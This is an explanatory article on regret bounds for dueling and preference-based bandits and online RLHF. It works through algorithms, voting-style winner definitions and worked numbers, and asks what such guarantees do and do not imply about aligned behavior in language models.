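# What regret bounds in preference-based bandits do and do not promise about aligned behavior

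## Bandits, comparisons and regret

A preference-based bandit is a learning algorithm that shows people pairs of options, observes which one they prefer, and shows better options as the answers accumulate. For example, chat assistants sometimes show a user two answers to the same question and ask the user to pick one. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, companies collect such choices during everyday use and either train later models on them or use them to compare existing models. If an assistant did this with every question and adjusted itself after each choice, the main theorem one could prove about it would be a regret bound. Such a bound guarantees that, under certain assumptions, the total quality lost while the assistant learns, measured against the best behavior available to it, stays below a known ceiling.

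Theorists use the same mathematics to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training language models on people's preferences. For example, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes the learner's goal as a policy that "best aligns with human values". Whether a regret bound implies anything about aligned behavior depends on what the loss measures, what the theorem compares it with, and what the theorem averages over.

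### Arms, rounds and regret

The word "bandit" comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. In the basic problem, described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a gambler faces K machines with unknown average payouts and has T plays. Each option is an arm, each play is a round, and T is the horizon. After each round the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose, so it has to spend some rounds on arms that may turn out to be poor. In one of Slivkins's examples, a news site picks a headline for each visitor. The headlines are the arms, and a click counts as a reward of 1.

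Often the learner sees a context, such as a reader's location or the text of a prompt, before it chooses an arm. Because a headline may suit some readers and put off others, the learner looks for a good policy, a rule that gives the probability of choosing each arm in each context. A language model is a policy in this sense, because it assigns a probability to each possible response (an arm) given a prompt (the context).

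Some problems allow higher rewards than others, so a raw total says little about how well an algorithm learns. Theorists therefore measure the loss against a comparator, which in the basic problem is the arm with the highest mean reward, μ*. If the learner picks arm a_t in round t, and that arm has mean reward μ(a_t), then its cumulative regret is

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

For example, if the best headline attracts 10% of readers and the site shows one that attracts 6% for 1,000 rounds, its regret is 40 clicks. Because the formula uses means, showing the best headline adds no regret even in a round when it gets no click. Regret also compares the site only with the most popular headline on its list, so if every headline on the list is misleading, a site that always shows the most popular one has zero regret.

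In a dueling bandit, the learner chooses two arms per round and observes only which one wins. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, give the usual definition of regret. Each arm's regret is the probability that people would prefer the best arm to it, minus one half, and the round's regret is the average for the two arms. If people would prefer the best arm to the first arm 70% of the time and to the second 60% of the time, the round's regret is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. When there is a single best arm, a round has zero regret only if the learner compares that arm with itself, which provides no information.

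A regret bound is mostly a statement about growth. The table leaves out constants and shows how far apart the common rates lie.

| Growth of total regret | At T = 10,000 | At T = 1,000,000 | Per round at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: log T | 9.2 | 13.8 | 0.000014 |
| Square root: √T | 100 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Linear: T/10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

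Sublinear regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round tends to zero, but the total can keep growing. Under a √T bound, going from one million rounds to four million raises the bound on total regret from 1,000 to 2,000. Linear regret indicates that the learner never corrects some mistake, as when a site settles on the wrong headline.

The rates depend on how the learner explores. Suppose a learner tries each of two arms N times, then plays the apparent winner for the rest of the run. The trials add up to N to the regret. The learner may still choose the wrong arm afterwards, but only if the two are within roughly √(log T / N) of each other, and it can then lose up to that much in every remaining round. A larger N increases the regret from the trials and reduces the regret from a wrong choice, and the best balance gives a total of about T^(2/3). Slivkins shows that a learner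 does better if it drops an arm as soon as it can be ruled out from the data, which lowers the bound to about √(KT log T). The same algorithm also has a logarithmic bound, in which each inferior arm contributes log T divided by its gap from the best arm. This bound can still be large when arms are hard to tell apart. With a gap of 0.01 and a million rounds, a single inferior arm contributes about 1,380, which is more than √T.

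### Averages, bad runs and the final choice

Regret varies from run to run because people's choices are noisy and many algorithms randomize. Busa-Fekete and colleagues distinguish bounds in expectation, which limit the average regret over all possible runs, from high-probability bounds, which limit the regret of a single run with a stated chance of failure δ. If 99 out of 100 million-round runs end with regret 500 and one ends with 50,500, the mean is 1,000, the figure in the table, although one run's regret was about 50 times that. A bound that holds with 99% probability could be near 500, but it would not limit the regret of the run that reached 50,500.

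*A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes this pattern of low expected regret with high variance, and *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) treats high-probability bounds as much more important than bounds on the average. High-probability bounds also leave out some runs. In Slivkins's proofs, all the learner's estimates stay within their error margins with probability at least 1 − 2/T². Regret in the other runs could be as high as T, so these runs add at most T × 2/T² = 2/T to the expected regret, or 0.000002 when T is a million. The proof can ignore them because they are rare, and it doesn't show how the learner behaves in them.

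Cumulative regret sums the gap between the best arm and the chosen arm over every round, while simple regret measures that gap only for the arm the learner finally recommends. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are the patients, so each wrong treatment does harm and cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics firm that tests several creams before selling one is concerned with the quality of the cream it sells, so simple regret is the right measure.

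A bound on cumulative regret also gives a bound on simple regret. If the learner recommends each arm with a probability equal to the share of rounds it spent on that arm, its expected simple regret is its expected cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds. An expected cumulative regret of 1,000 over a million rounds therefore gives an expected simple regret of 0.001. Yet Bubeck and colleagues also prove that the smaller the cumulative regret an algorithm guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be in some problems. An algorithm with the best cumulative rate tries inferior arms only about log T times in T rounds, which leaves more uncertainty about which arm is best than testing all arms equally.

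A company that trains a language model on the choices of paid raters and then releases it as a fixed model resembles the cosmetics firm, while an assistant that keeps learning from its users resembles the medical trial. Some RLHF theory therefore leaves out cumulative regret. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds only the final policy's shortfall, which under its assumptions shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n training prompts.

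### What a comparison reveals

A user who picks one answer over another reports no score. To get from choices to rewards, most RLHF work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a hidden reward r and sets

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. If a has reward 2 and b has reward 1, people prefer a with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. In this model, the strength of a preference shows only in how often people choose the same way, not in any single choice.

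If a had reward 102 and b had reward 101, the difference would still be 1 and the probability still 0.73, so no number of comparisons could distinguish this case from the previous one. Adding a constant to the rewards of all the responses to a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, changes none of the predictions. Comparisons can therefore establish that one answer is better than another, and by how much, but not that either is good enough. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a preference dataset is often merely better than the alternative, and that sometimes both are wrong. If two answers to a question about a drug both give a dangerous dose, the rater still picks one, and the model learns from that choice.

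Regret is the difference between the comparator's reward and the learner's, so the unknown constant cancels here too. This is why a learner that sees only comparisons can have a regret bound. For the same reason, the bound cannot guarantee that a response meets an absolute standard of safety.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences form a consistent order, so someone who tends to prefer a to b and b to c will tend to prefer a to c. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real preferences violate this assumption.

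### Online RLHF

Before preference training begins, developers usually train the model to imitate good answers. Online RLHF then repeats four steps, which *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out in much this form:

1. The current model writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. People compare the responses, and their choices join a growing dataset.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a program that scores responses, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula.
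4. They update the language model to write responses that score higher, and return to the first step.

Step 3 fits the reward model by penalizing it more when it assigned a lower probability to the rater's choice. If the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, it assigns that choice a probability of 0.73 and incurs a loss of −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.31, and the fit would have moved the two scores closer together.

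In much of bandit theory, the learner updates after every comparison. Updating a large model takes a lot of compute, so *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) analyzes a version that collects a large batch of comparisons between updates, which is closer to practice. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Claude and the LLaMA models among the systems that have used iterative RLHF, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep revising the preference data and the reward models.

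Training on a fixed dataset leaves out the return to step 1. The model learns from comparisons collected earlier, often between other models' responses, and developers cannot ask raters about new ones. If the dataset lacks some kind of response, the reward model must extrapolate its value. Under online RLHF, raters will soon judge such responses if the model starts to write them, but this correction covers only what the model actually writes. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* points out that standard online sampling relies on the model's own randomness to produce variety. Raters may never see a response that the model gives once in a million prompts, whether it is excellent or disastrous.

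Step 4 normally penalizes the new model for departing from the reference policy, a copy of the model from before preference training. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and a language model that optimizes it too hard can score well while writing bad text. Lambert lists repetition, sudden switches of language and confident but wrong mathematics among the symptoms. Developers usually measure the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how probable each response is under the two models. It is the average, over the new model's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the reference policy's, and it is zero when the models are identical.

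Suppose that only two responses are possible and that the new model gives the first a probability of 90%. If the reference policy gave it 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. If the reference policy gave it 1%, the divergence is about 3.8, ten times as much. The penalty thus falls most heavily on a model that makes a habit of what the reference policy hardly ever did. Step 4 then maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy,

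where a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. Whether closeness is a safeguard depends on how the reference policy behaves.

### From regret to aligned behavior

Aligned behavior here means acting as the people concerned would want on reflection, including in rare cases. Winning comparisons is not enough, because a user may pick the more flattering of two answers and later wish for the more accurate one, and an answer may affect people who never saw it. The definition includes rare cases because an average gives them almost no weight. That does little damage in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can cause unacceptable harm, but it may do a great deal elsewhere. To infer aligned behavior from a regret bound, one has to assume that the comparator is itself worth matching, that the preference model can represent what people actually prefer, that raters choose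 what serves them, that their preferences stay the same while the system learns, and that neither the average over rounds nor the average over runs hides an unacceptable error.

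## How a dueling bandit earns its regret bound

The dueling bandit problem comes from web search. A company might install a search engine on a customer's internal network without knowing which of the engine's K ranking methods works best there. Users rarely rate search results but do click on them, so the engine can merge two rankings into one list and see which ranking's results attract the clicks. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) turned this into a mathematical problem in which the ranking methods are the arms and a user's clicks decide each duel. The paper also gave an algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically, and the proof shows what such a guarantee depends on.

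### Two ways to count the loss

Yue and colleagues define the gap between arms a and b as ε(a, b) = P(a beats b) − 1/2. A round's strong regret is the sum of the gaps between the best arm and each of the two arms shown, which is twice the usual definition's average. Its weak regret is the smaller of those two gaps. In the earlier example, people would prefer the best arm to the two arms shown 70% and 60% of the time, so the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, the strong regret is 0.3, and the weak regret is 0.1.

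Both numbers correspond to shares of users. If someone picked one of these two arms at random, 65% of users would have preferred the best arm. That exceeds one half by 0.15, which is half the strong regret. If someone always picked the better of the two arms, 60% would have preferred the best arm. That exceeds one half by 0.1, which is the weak regret.

Weak regret suits an interface in which users can ignore the worse option. If an assistant shows two answers and the user keeps one, the other may do no harm beyond the time it takes to read. Any round that includes the best arm has zero weak regret, so a learner can keep showing that arm while it tries others beside it. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe an algorithm called Winner Stays, in which the winner of each duel meets a new opponent. Its expected total weak regret stays below a constant however long it runs. But weak regret counts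 only the better arm in each pair, while strong regret counts both. A learner that paired the best answer with a dangerous one in every round would therefore have zero weak regret, even if some users acted on the dangerous answer.

Neither measure reflects how much worse people find an answer. If 60% of users would find an answer worse than the best one, its gap is 0.1, whether they would find it slightly worse or disastrous.

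### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that duels are independent and that the probabilities stay fixed, which fails if preferences change during learning. It also assumes that the arms can be ranked from best to worst, with each arm beating all those below it more than half the time. Two further conditions concern the sizes of the gaps between three arms A, B and C, ranked in that order.

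- Strong stochastic transitivity: the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B, and at least as large as the gap between B and C. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C at least 70% of the time.
- The stochastic triangle inequality: the gap between A and C is at most the sum of the other two gaps. In the same example the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so people can prefer A to C at most 80% of the time.

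The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. It multiplies the odds along the chain, so odds of 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1 give odds of 3.5 to 1, which means people prefer A to C about 78% of the time.

Strong stochastic transitivity ensures that no arm is harder to tell from the best arm than the runner-up is. Without it, people might prefer A to B 60% of the time but A to C only 51% of the time, even though C is the worst of the three. The learner would then need about 100 times as many duels to establish that A is better than C as to establish that A is better than B. The triangle inequality limits regret that the learner cannot observe. The regret from a duel between B and C depends on how far each falls short of A, but the duel provides evidence only about the gap between B and C.

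### Interleaved Filter

The algorithm of Yue and colleagues, Interleaved Filter, searches for the best arm and then shows that arm for the rest of the run. They give two versions, and the one with the better bound works as follows:

1. Pick one arm at random as the candidate.
2. Compare the candidate with each remaining arm once, in turn, and keep repeating the cycle. For each opponent, record the share of duels the candidate has won and put a confidence interval around it. After t duels the interval extends √(log(1/δ)/t) on either side, with δ = 1/(TK²).
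3. Drop an opponent when its interval lies entirely above 1/2, because the candidate is almost certainly better.
4. If an opponent's interval lies entirely below 1/2, drop the candidate and put that opponent in its place. Also drop every arm that has lost more than half of its duels against the old candidate, even if its interval still includes 1/2. Then start all the counts again.
5. When only one arm is left, compare it with itself until round T.

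Suppose there are 10 arms and a million rounds. Then δ is one in 100 million, and the interval extends √(18.4/t) on either side. If the candidate wins 95% of its duels against some opponent, the interval excludes 1/2 after about 90 duels. If it wins 70%, this takes about 460 duels, and if it wins 55%, about 7,400.

The extra pruning in step 4 drops arms that did worse than the old candidate, even though the evidence against them is weak. The new candidate beat the old one by a clear margin, so under strong stochastic transitivity we can conclude with the usual confidence that the new candidate is better than each pruned arm.

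Running the matches side by side keeps the learner from spending many rounds on two poor arms. Suppose two arms each lose to the best arm 99% of the time, and one of them beats the other 50.1% of the time. A knockout tournament that paired them would need about 18 million duels to tell which is better, and each duel would incur nearly the highest possible regret. In Interleaved Filter, if one of the two is the candidate, the best arm replaces it after about 80 duels, which ends the match between the poor arms.

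### From duels to the bound

The proof bounds the regret from one match, meaning all the duels between one candidate and one opponent, then counts the matches and allows for mistakes. Let ε be the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, and suppose the current candidate falls short of the best arm by Δ. The best arm is among the opponents, so it replaces the candidate after roughly log(TK)/Δ² duels, which ends the candidate's other matches. If an opponent is worse than the candidate by at most Δ, the triangle inequality limits the strong regret of each duel to 3Δ, so the whole match adds regret on the order of log(TK)/Δ. An opponent that is further behind adds more regret per duel, but the candidate eliminates it sooner, and the total is no larger. Since Δ is at least ε, and log(TK) is at most 2 log T when T is at least K, the regret from a match is on the order of (log T)/ε. The same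 limit holds if the candidate is the best arm, because every opponent then trails it by at least ε.

As long as the algorithm makes no mistakes, each new candidate is better than the last. In the worst case it is equally likely to be any of the better arms, so the number of candidates grows only as log K. With 10 arms, starting from the worst, there are about four candidates on average. If each candidate played every remaining arm, the number of matches would be on the order of K log K. Pruning removes the extra logarithm by dropping arms that have lost most of their duels against a candidate when that candidate is beaten. Each arm worse than the beaten candidate has at least an even chance of being dropped this way, so it plays at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 matches on average against candidates better than itself. The total number of matches is then on the order of K, and the expected regret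 of a run without mistakes is on the order of (K/ε) log T.

Mistakes remain. The algorithm decides a given match wrongly with probability at most 1/(TK²). There are at most K² matches, so the chance of any mistake during the run is at most 1/T. After a mistake, the algorithm may have dropped the best arm. It then settles on a worse one and compares that arm with itself until the end, which gives it no data that could reveal the error. The proof charges such a run the largest possible regret, which is of order T:

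E[R(T)] ≤ (1 − 1/T) × (expected regret of the search) + (1/T) × O(T).

The last term is a constant because T cancels. Over a million rounds, a run that settles immediately on an arm with a gap of 0.05 has a strong regret of 100,000. If this happens in at most one run in a million, it adds at most 0.1 to the expected regret.

Ignoring constants, the bound for K = 10, ε = 0.05 and T = 1,000,000 is (10/0.05) × 13.8 ≈ 2,760, or 0.0028 per round. A learner that always showed the runner-up would have a regret of 100,000. The bound grows by only about 140 when T doubles, but it doubles when ε is halved.

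Yue and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate across all such problems. For any inferior arm, there is a slightly different problem in which that arm is the best. To tell the two problems apart, a learner needs on the order of (log T)/ε² duels involving that arm, or about 5,500 in this example. If it drops the arm much earlier, it risks very high regret in the other problem. A logarithmic bound therefore requires the learner to show people inferior options, and to show them more often the closer they are to the best one.

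### Weaker conditions on the gaps

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) write in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* that the conditions on the gaps often fail in practice. Their algorithm, RUCB, assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, meaning an arm that beats each of the others more than half the time. It uses the top of each pairwise probability's confidence interval as an optimistic estimate. In each round, it picks a champion at random from the arms that could still beat all the others on these estimates, then compares it with the arm that has the best optimistic chance of beating it. Unlike Interleaved Filter, RUCB does not need to know T in advance, and its bound holds after every round.

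Dropping the transitivity conditions made the bound looser. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, give RUCB's rate as K log T/Δ² + K², where Δ is now the gap between the Condorcet winner and its closest rival. For 10 arms and a gap of 0.05, this comes to about 55,000 instead of 2,760. They removed the extra factor of 1/Δ by running two ordinary bandit algorithms against each other. One chooses the first arm and the other chooses the second, and each receives a reward when its arm wins. The expected regret of the duels, measured by the average gap, then equals the average of the two algorithms' expected regrets. Each algorithm's rewards depend on the other's changing choices, so Saha and Gaillard use a bandit algorithm that works even when an adversary sets the rewards. In their bound, each inferior arm contributes on the order of log T divided by its gap, which matches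 the known lower bound.

Saha and Gaillard also state the constants. With 10 arms, a million rounds and every gap equal to 0.05, their bound is about 12,200 when regret is measured by the average gap. That corresponds to a strong regret of 24,400, which is nearly nine times the figure without constants but a quarter of the regret from always showing a runner-up. If only one arm has a gap of 0.05 and the other eight have gaps of 0.25, the bound on average-gap regret falls to about 3,600. The same algorithm also satisfies a bound of 4√(KT) + 1, which does not depend on the gaps. This bound holds even if the preferences differ from round to round, but regret is still measured against a single fixed arm.

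### When no arm beats all the others

A Condorcet winner need not exist, even if every user has a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

How often this happens depends on what users want. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, used simulated clicks to estimate the preferences between 136 simple methods of ranking search results. When the simulated users were looking for one specific page, one method beat all the others. When they were reading about a broad topic and continued past the first good result, no method did. The researchers then drew random subsets of the methods and found that a Condorcet winner became rapidly less likely as the subsets grew. Because the clicks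 were simulated, the exact frequencies may not hold for real users. But Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, argue that assuming a Condorcet winner exists is even less realistic for a large and varied class of policies, where a single policy would have to beat every other.

An algorithm designed for a Condorcet winner can fail badly without one. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) describes the result as unpredictable. In a test by Zoghi and colleagues with five ranking methods and no Condorcet winner, RUCB's regret grew linearly. Measuring regret in such cases requires another definition of the best arm, and the literature on dueling bandits borrows several from the theory of voting and from game theory:

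- Condorcet winner: the arm that beats every other arm more than half the time, if there is one.
- Copeland winner: an arm that beats the largest number of other arms.
- Borda winner: the arm with the highest average probability of winning against the other arms.
- Von Neumann winner: a rule for choosing an arm at random that wins at least half the time against every arm.

An arm's Copeland score is the share of other arms it beats, and a Copeland winner is an arm with the highest score. One always exists, though several arms may tie. If one arm beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), it is the only Copeland winner. Copeland regret adds up how far the scores of the two arms shown fall below the winner's. Zoghi and colleagues (2015) give two algorithms for minimizing it. Leaving out constants and gaps, regret grows as K² + K log T for one and K log K log T for the other. For a million rounds,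 these come to about 240 and 320 with 10 arms, and about 257,000 and 43,000 with 500 arms. Neither rate requires a Condorcet winner to exist. But the Copeland score ignores margins, so an arm that wins ten comparisons with 51% each scores higher than one that wins nine with 99% each and narrowly loses the tenth.

The Borda winner takes margins into account, and a learner can find it with an ordinary bandit algorithm. As Zoghi and colleagues explain, the learner compares each arm the algorithm selects with a randomly chosen opponent and counts a win as the reward. The usual logarithmic bound then applies to regret from the selected arms, but users also see the opponents. If the opponents' shortfall counts too, regret grows linearly, because the method never stops drawing poor opponents.

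Von Neumann winners always exist because a duel is a symmetric game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player in such a game has a random strategy that at least breaks even against anything the opponent does. In the cycle of A, B and C, this strategy shows each answer a third of the time. Some work on online RLHF aims for this kind of winner. The strategy's guarantee covers only the average over the random draws. Whichever answer it draws in the cycle, there is another answer that two thirds of users would have preferred.

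To find such a winner, Dudík and colleagues also let two bandit algorithms play against each other, but the algorithms choose among policies, so the best response can depend on the context. With high probability, the regret against every policy in the class is at most on the order of √(KT log N), where N is the number of policies. With 10 arms and a million rounds, this is about 8,300 for a thousand policies and 11,800 for a million, again without constants. The bound thus grows slowly with the number of policies, but a larger class takes more computation because the algorithm stores a weight for each policy. Dudík and colleagues also give faster methods, whose regret grows as T^(2/3). A later paper, *Efficient and optimal algorithms for contextual dueling bandits under realizability*, gives a fast algorithm that achieves the optimal rate. The algorithm relies on realizability, the assumption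 that the true preference function belongs to the class the learner searches.

### Choosing between the definitions

The definitions often give different winners. Zoghi and colleagues compared them on random subsets of their 136 ranking methods. The Copeland and Borda winners were the same in only 51% of cases, but in 99.9% of cases a Copeland winner was among the arms that the von Neumann winner might draw.

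Dudík and colleagues prefer the von Neumann winner, partly because the other definitions can select an arm that loses heavily to another. In one of their examples, with five arms, one arm is both the Copeland and the Borda winner, yet it loses to another arm 75% of the time. They also object that adding copies of an arm can change the Copeland or Borda winner. If three arms form a cycle and each beats all the remaining arms, the three tie as Copeland winners. Adding a copy of one of them gives an extra victory to the arm that beats it, which becomes the sole winner. The von Neumann winner splits the original arm's probability between the two copies. Language models can express the same answer in many ways, so a definition that depends on the number of copies is awkward for them.

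Zoghi and colleagues favor the Condorcet winner over the Borda winner because they think the aim is to suit the system's users. They argue that most users offered both would choose the Condorcet winner, so it does not matter how the two arms fare against any others. This argument is strong when only the two winners are in question and the majority is large. It is weaker when the majority is small, as in the table below, which gives the probability that the arm in each row beats the arm in each column.

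| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Arms beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 0.99 | 1 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | 0 | 0.25 |

A is the Condorcet winner, and therefore also the Copeland and the von Neumann winner. B is the Borda winner by a wide margin. Strong stochastic transitivity fails here, because it would require people to prefer A to C at least 99% of the time. So Interleaved Filter's guarantee does not apply, but Saha and Gaillard's does.

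A learner that always shows A has zero Condorcet regret, but its Borda regret is 0.74 − 0.51 = 0.23 per round, or 230,000 over a million rounds. A learner that always shows B has zero Borda regret, but its Condorcet regret, averaged over the two arms shown, is 0.01 per round, or 10,000 over a million rounds. In both cases, the nonzero regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

Condorcet regret also treats B and C alike, since both lose to A 51% of the time. Replacing B with C adds no regret, although 99% of people would object to the change. For three arms and a million rounds, Saha and Gaillard's gap-free bound is about 6,900. A learner could show nothing but C in 690,000 of those rounds and still satisfy the bound. Their algorithm may well do better, but this bound does not guarantee it.

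The same probabilities can also describe very different groups of people. In one group, 50% of users rank the answers A, B, C, 1% rank them A, C, B, and 49% rank them B, C, A. A is the first choice of 51% and the last choice of 49%, as might happen if it took one side of a political dispute, while B is the first or second choice of all but 1%. Many people would regard B as the better answer to give everyone. In another group, each user is torn between two kinds of answer, and C is simply B with an obvious mistake in it. Every user then picks A over either of the others about half the time and almost always picks B over C. Here A and B are about equally good, and B has a high Borda score because C is on the list. If the developers removed C, A would become the Borda winner, with 0.51 against 0.49.

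Suppose one company trains an assistant to minimize Condorcet regret and another trains one to minimize Borda regret, both with the same users. Eventually one assistant shows A and the other shows B, and each company can prove that its average regret tends to zero. If both companies claim to have learned what people prefer, their claims contradict each other. More comparisons would not resolve the contradiction, because both companies already know all three probabilities. To choose between A and B, they would have to decide whether a narrow majority should prevail over a large minority, and whether an answer's score should depend on which other answers are on the list.

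## What online RLHF theorems prove about language models

The bounds for K arms grow with K, so they are of little use when the arms are whole responses. A model that writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500 possible responses to every prompt, more than any learner can try. Each comparison therefore has to provide information about responses that nobody has compared, and theorems about online RLHF make this possible by assuming something about the form of the reward function.

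### Rewards built from features

The simplest assumption is that each response to a prompt is described by d numbers, called features, and that its reward is a weighted sum of them. The features might record how long the response is and whether it cites a source. The learner must estimate the weights, which are the same for every prompt. If people prefer medical answers that cite a source, the learner will predict the same preference for legal answers, unless the features distinguish the two subjects.

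*Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) analyzes a setting in which the learner receives K candidate responses each round and shows two to a person, who chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry model. Regret for the round is the reward of the best candidate minus the average reward of the two responses shown. The comparator therefore differs from prompt to prompt, but it is always one of the candidates. Because regret is measured in units of reward instead of probabilities of winning, a response 10 points below the best adds twice as much regret as one 5 points below, although people would choose the best response over either one more than 99% of the time.

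Their first algorithm, which later papers credit to Saha (2021), works as follows:

1. Show random pairs for a while, so that the data cover every feature.
2. Fit the weights to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, the method developers use to fit reward models.
3. Put a confidence ellipsoid around the fitted weights, a region that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. It is narrow in the directions that past comparisons have tested and wide in the others.
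4. Call a candidate promising if, against every other candidate, its estimated lead (which may be negative) plus the uncertainty about that lead is above zero.
5. Show the two promising candidates whose difference in reward is most uncertain, and return to step 2.

The uncertainty about a pair is the radius of the ellipsoid times the width of the pair. The radius is about √d/κ, where κ is a constant that depends on the range of the rewards. The width shrinks as the learner gathers similar comparisons. If n earlier pairs differed only in the same feature, by one unit, the next such pair has a width of 1/√n, so 100 comparisons bring it down to 0.1 and 10,000 to 0.01. In general, a new pair has width √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where z is the difference between the features of a pair's two responses and V is the sum of zzᵀ over all past pairs.

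The proof bounds regret using widths. As long as the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the best candidate is among the promising ones. Any other promising candidate trails it by at most twice the radius times the width of that pair, because the learner would otherwise have ruled that candidate out. The learner shows the promising pair with the largest width, so neither response shown trails the best by more than twice the radius times the width of the pair shown.

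The widths in a single direction are 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, and the first n add up to about 2√n. With d directions and T/d rounds for each, the total is about d × 2√(T/d) = 2√(dT). Multiplying this by the radius √d/κ gives a regret bound of order d√T/κ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The number of candidates, K, does not appear in this bound. Saha and Gopalan also prove that no algorithm can achieve regret that grows more slowly than √(dT), and they give a second algorithm whose regret grows as √(dT log K), which is an improvement only if log K is smaller than d. With 10 candidates, log K is 2.3, but if the candidates were all 10^500 responses, it would be about 1,150.

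Step 5 treats a response as promising until the data rule it out, so during learning the algorithm is likely to show people unusual responses with poorly tested features. If a response it shows is dangerous, the person sees it because nobody has yet rejected anything similar. Only a modified algorithm, with a constraint that ties it to a baseline, limits how bad the early rounds can be.

### The cost of a wide reward range

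The constant κ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences that can occur. At a difference of z the slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 when two responses have equal rewards and falls quickly as the gap grows. If the rewards of the best and worst responses differ by B, then κ = σ(B)(1 − σ(B)).

| Reward range B | How often the best response beats the worst | κ | 1/κ |
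|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

Ignoring constants, the regret bound d√T/κ is about 95,000 for 10 features, a million rounds and a reward range B of 2, or roughly 0.1 per round. When B is 10, the bound rises to 220 million, although regret over a million rounds cannot exceed 10 million. At that reward range, the bound stays above the maximum possible regret until about 485 million rounds.

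Large reward gaps are hard to estimate because the probability of rejection barely changes with them. People reject a response 99.995% of the time if its reward trails the best by 10, and 99.998% of the time if it trails by 11. A learner would need hundreds of thousands of comparisons to tell the two cases apart. But it can stop showing the response once it establishes that the response is much worse than the best, which takes only a few comparisons. Later in the run, most comparisons are between responses with similar rewards, where the slope of the choice probability is close to 0.25. The factor 1/κ appears because the proof applies the smallest slope to every round.

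More careful proofs avoid this. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, track the factor in the bounds for several linear algorithms and for a more flexible model, whose 2024 bound contains 1/κ², or about 485 million when B is 10. They report that Kayal and colleagues removed the dependence from that model's bound in 2025. Their own algorithm works with any class of reward functions and shows the pair of responses with the highest sum of the two estimated rewards and the uncertainty about the difference between them. That uncertainty is zero when a response is paired with itself, so the algorithm favours distinct responses early on.

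The leading term of their bound contains the slope at the best response instead of the worst slope anywhere. They conclude that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from rewards directly. This holds for the leading term, which dominates in a long enough run. A lower-order term still contains 1/κ, and when that factor is 22,000, this term could dominate for a long time.

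### Regret against a policy that stays near the reference

The comparator in these theorems is the best response to each prompt, and regret grows as √T. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove the same rate for tasks with several steps, using an algorithm that draws a plausible value function at random and acts on it. In practice, developers add a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and a theorem about this practice needs a different comparator. Most papers write the penalty's weight β as 1/η, so a larger η means a weaker penalty. The policy that maximizes the objective, average reward minus the penalty, has a simple formula. It gives each response a probability proportional to

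(probability under the reference policy) × e^(η × reward).

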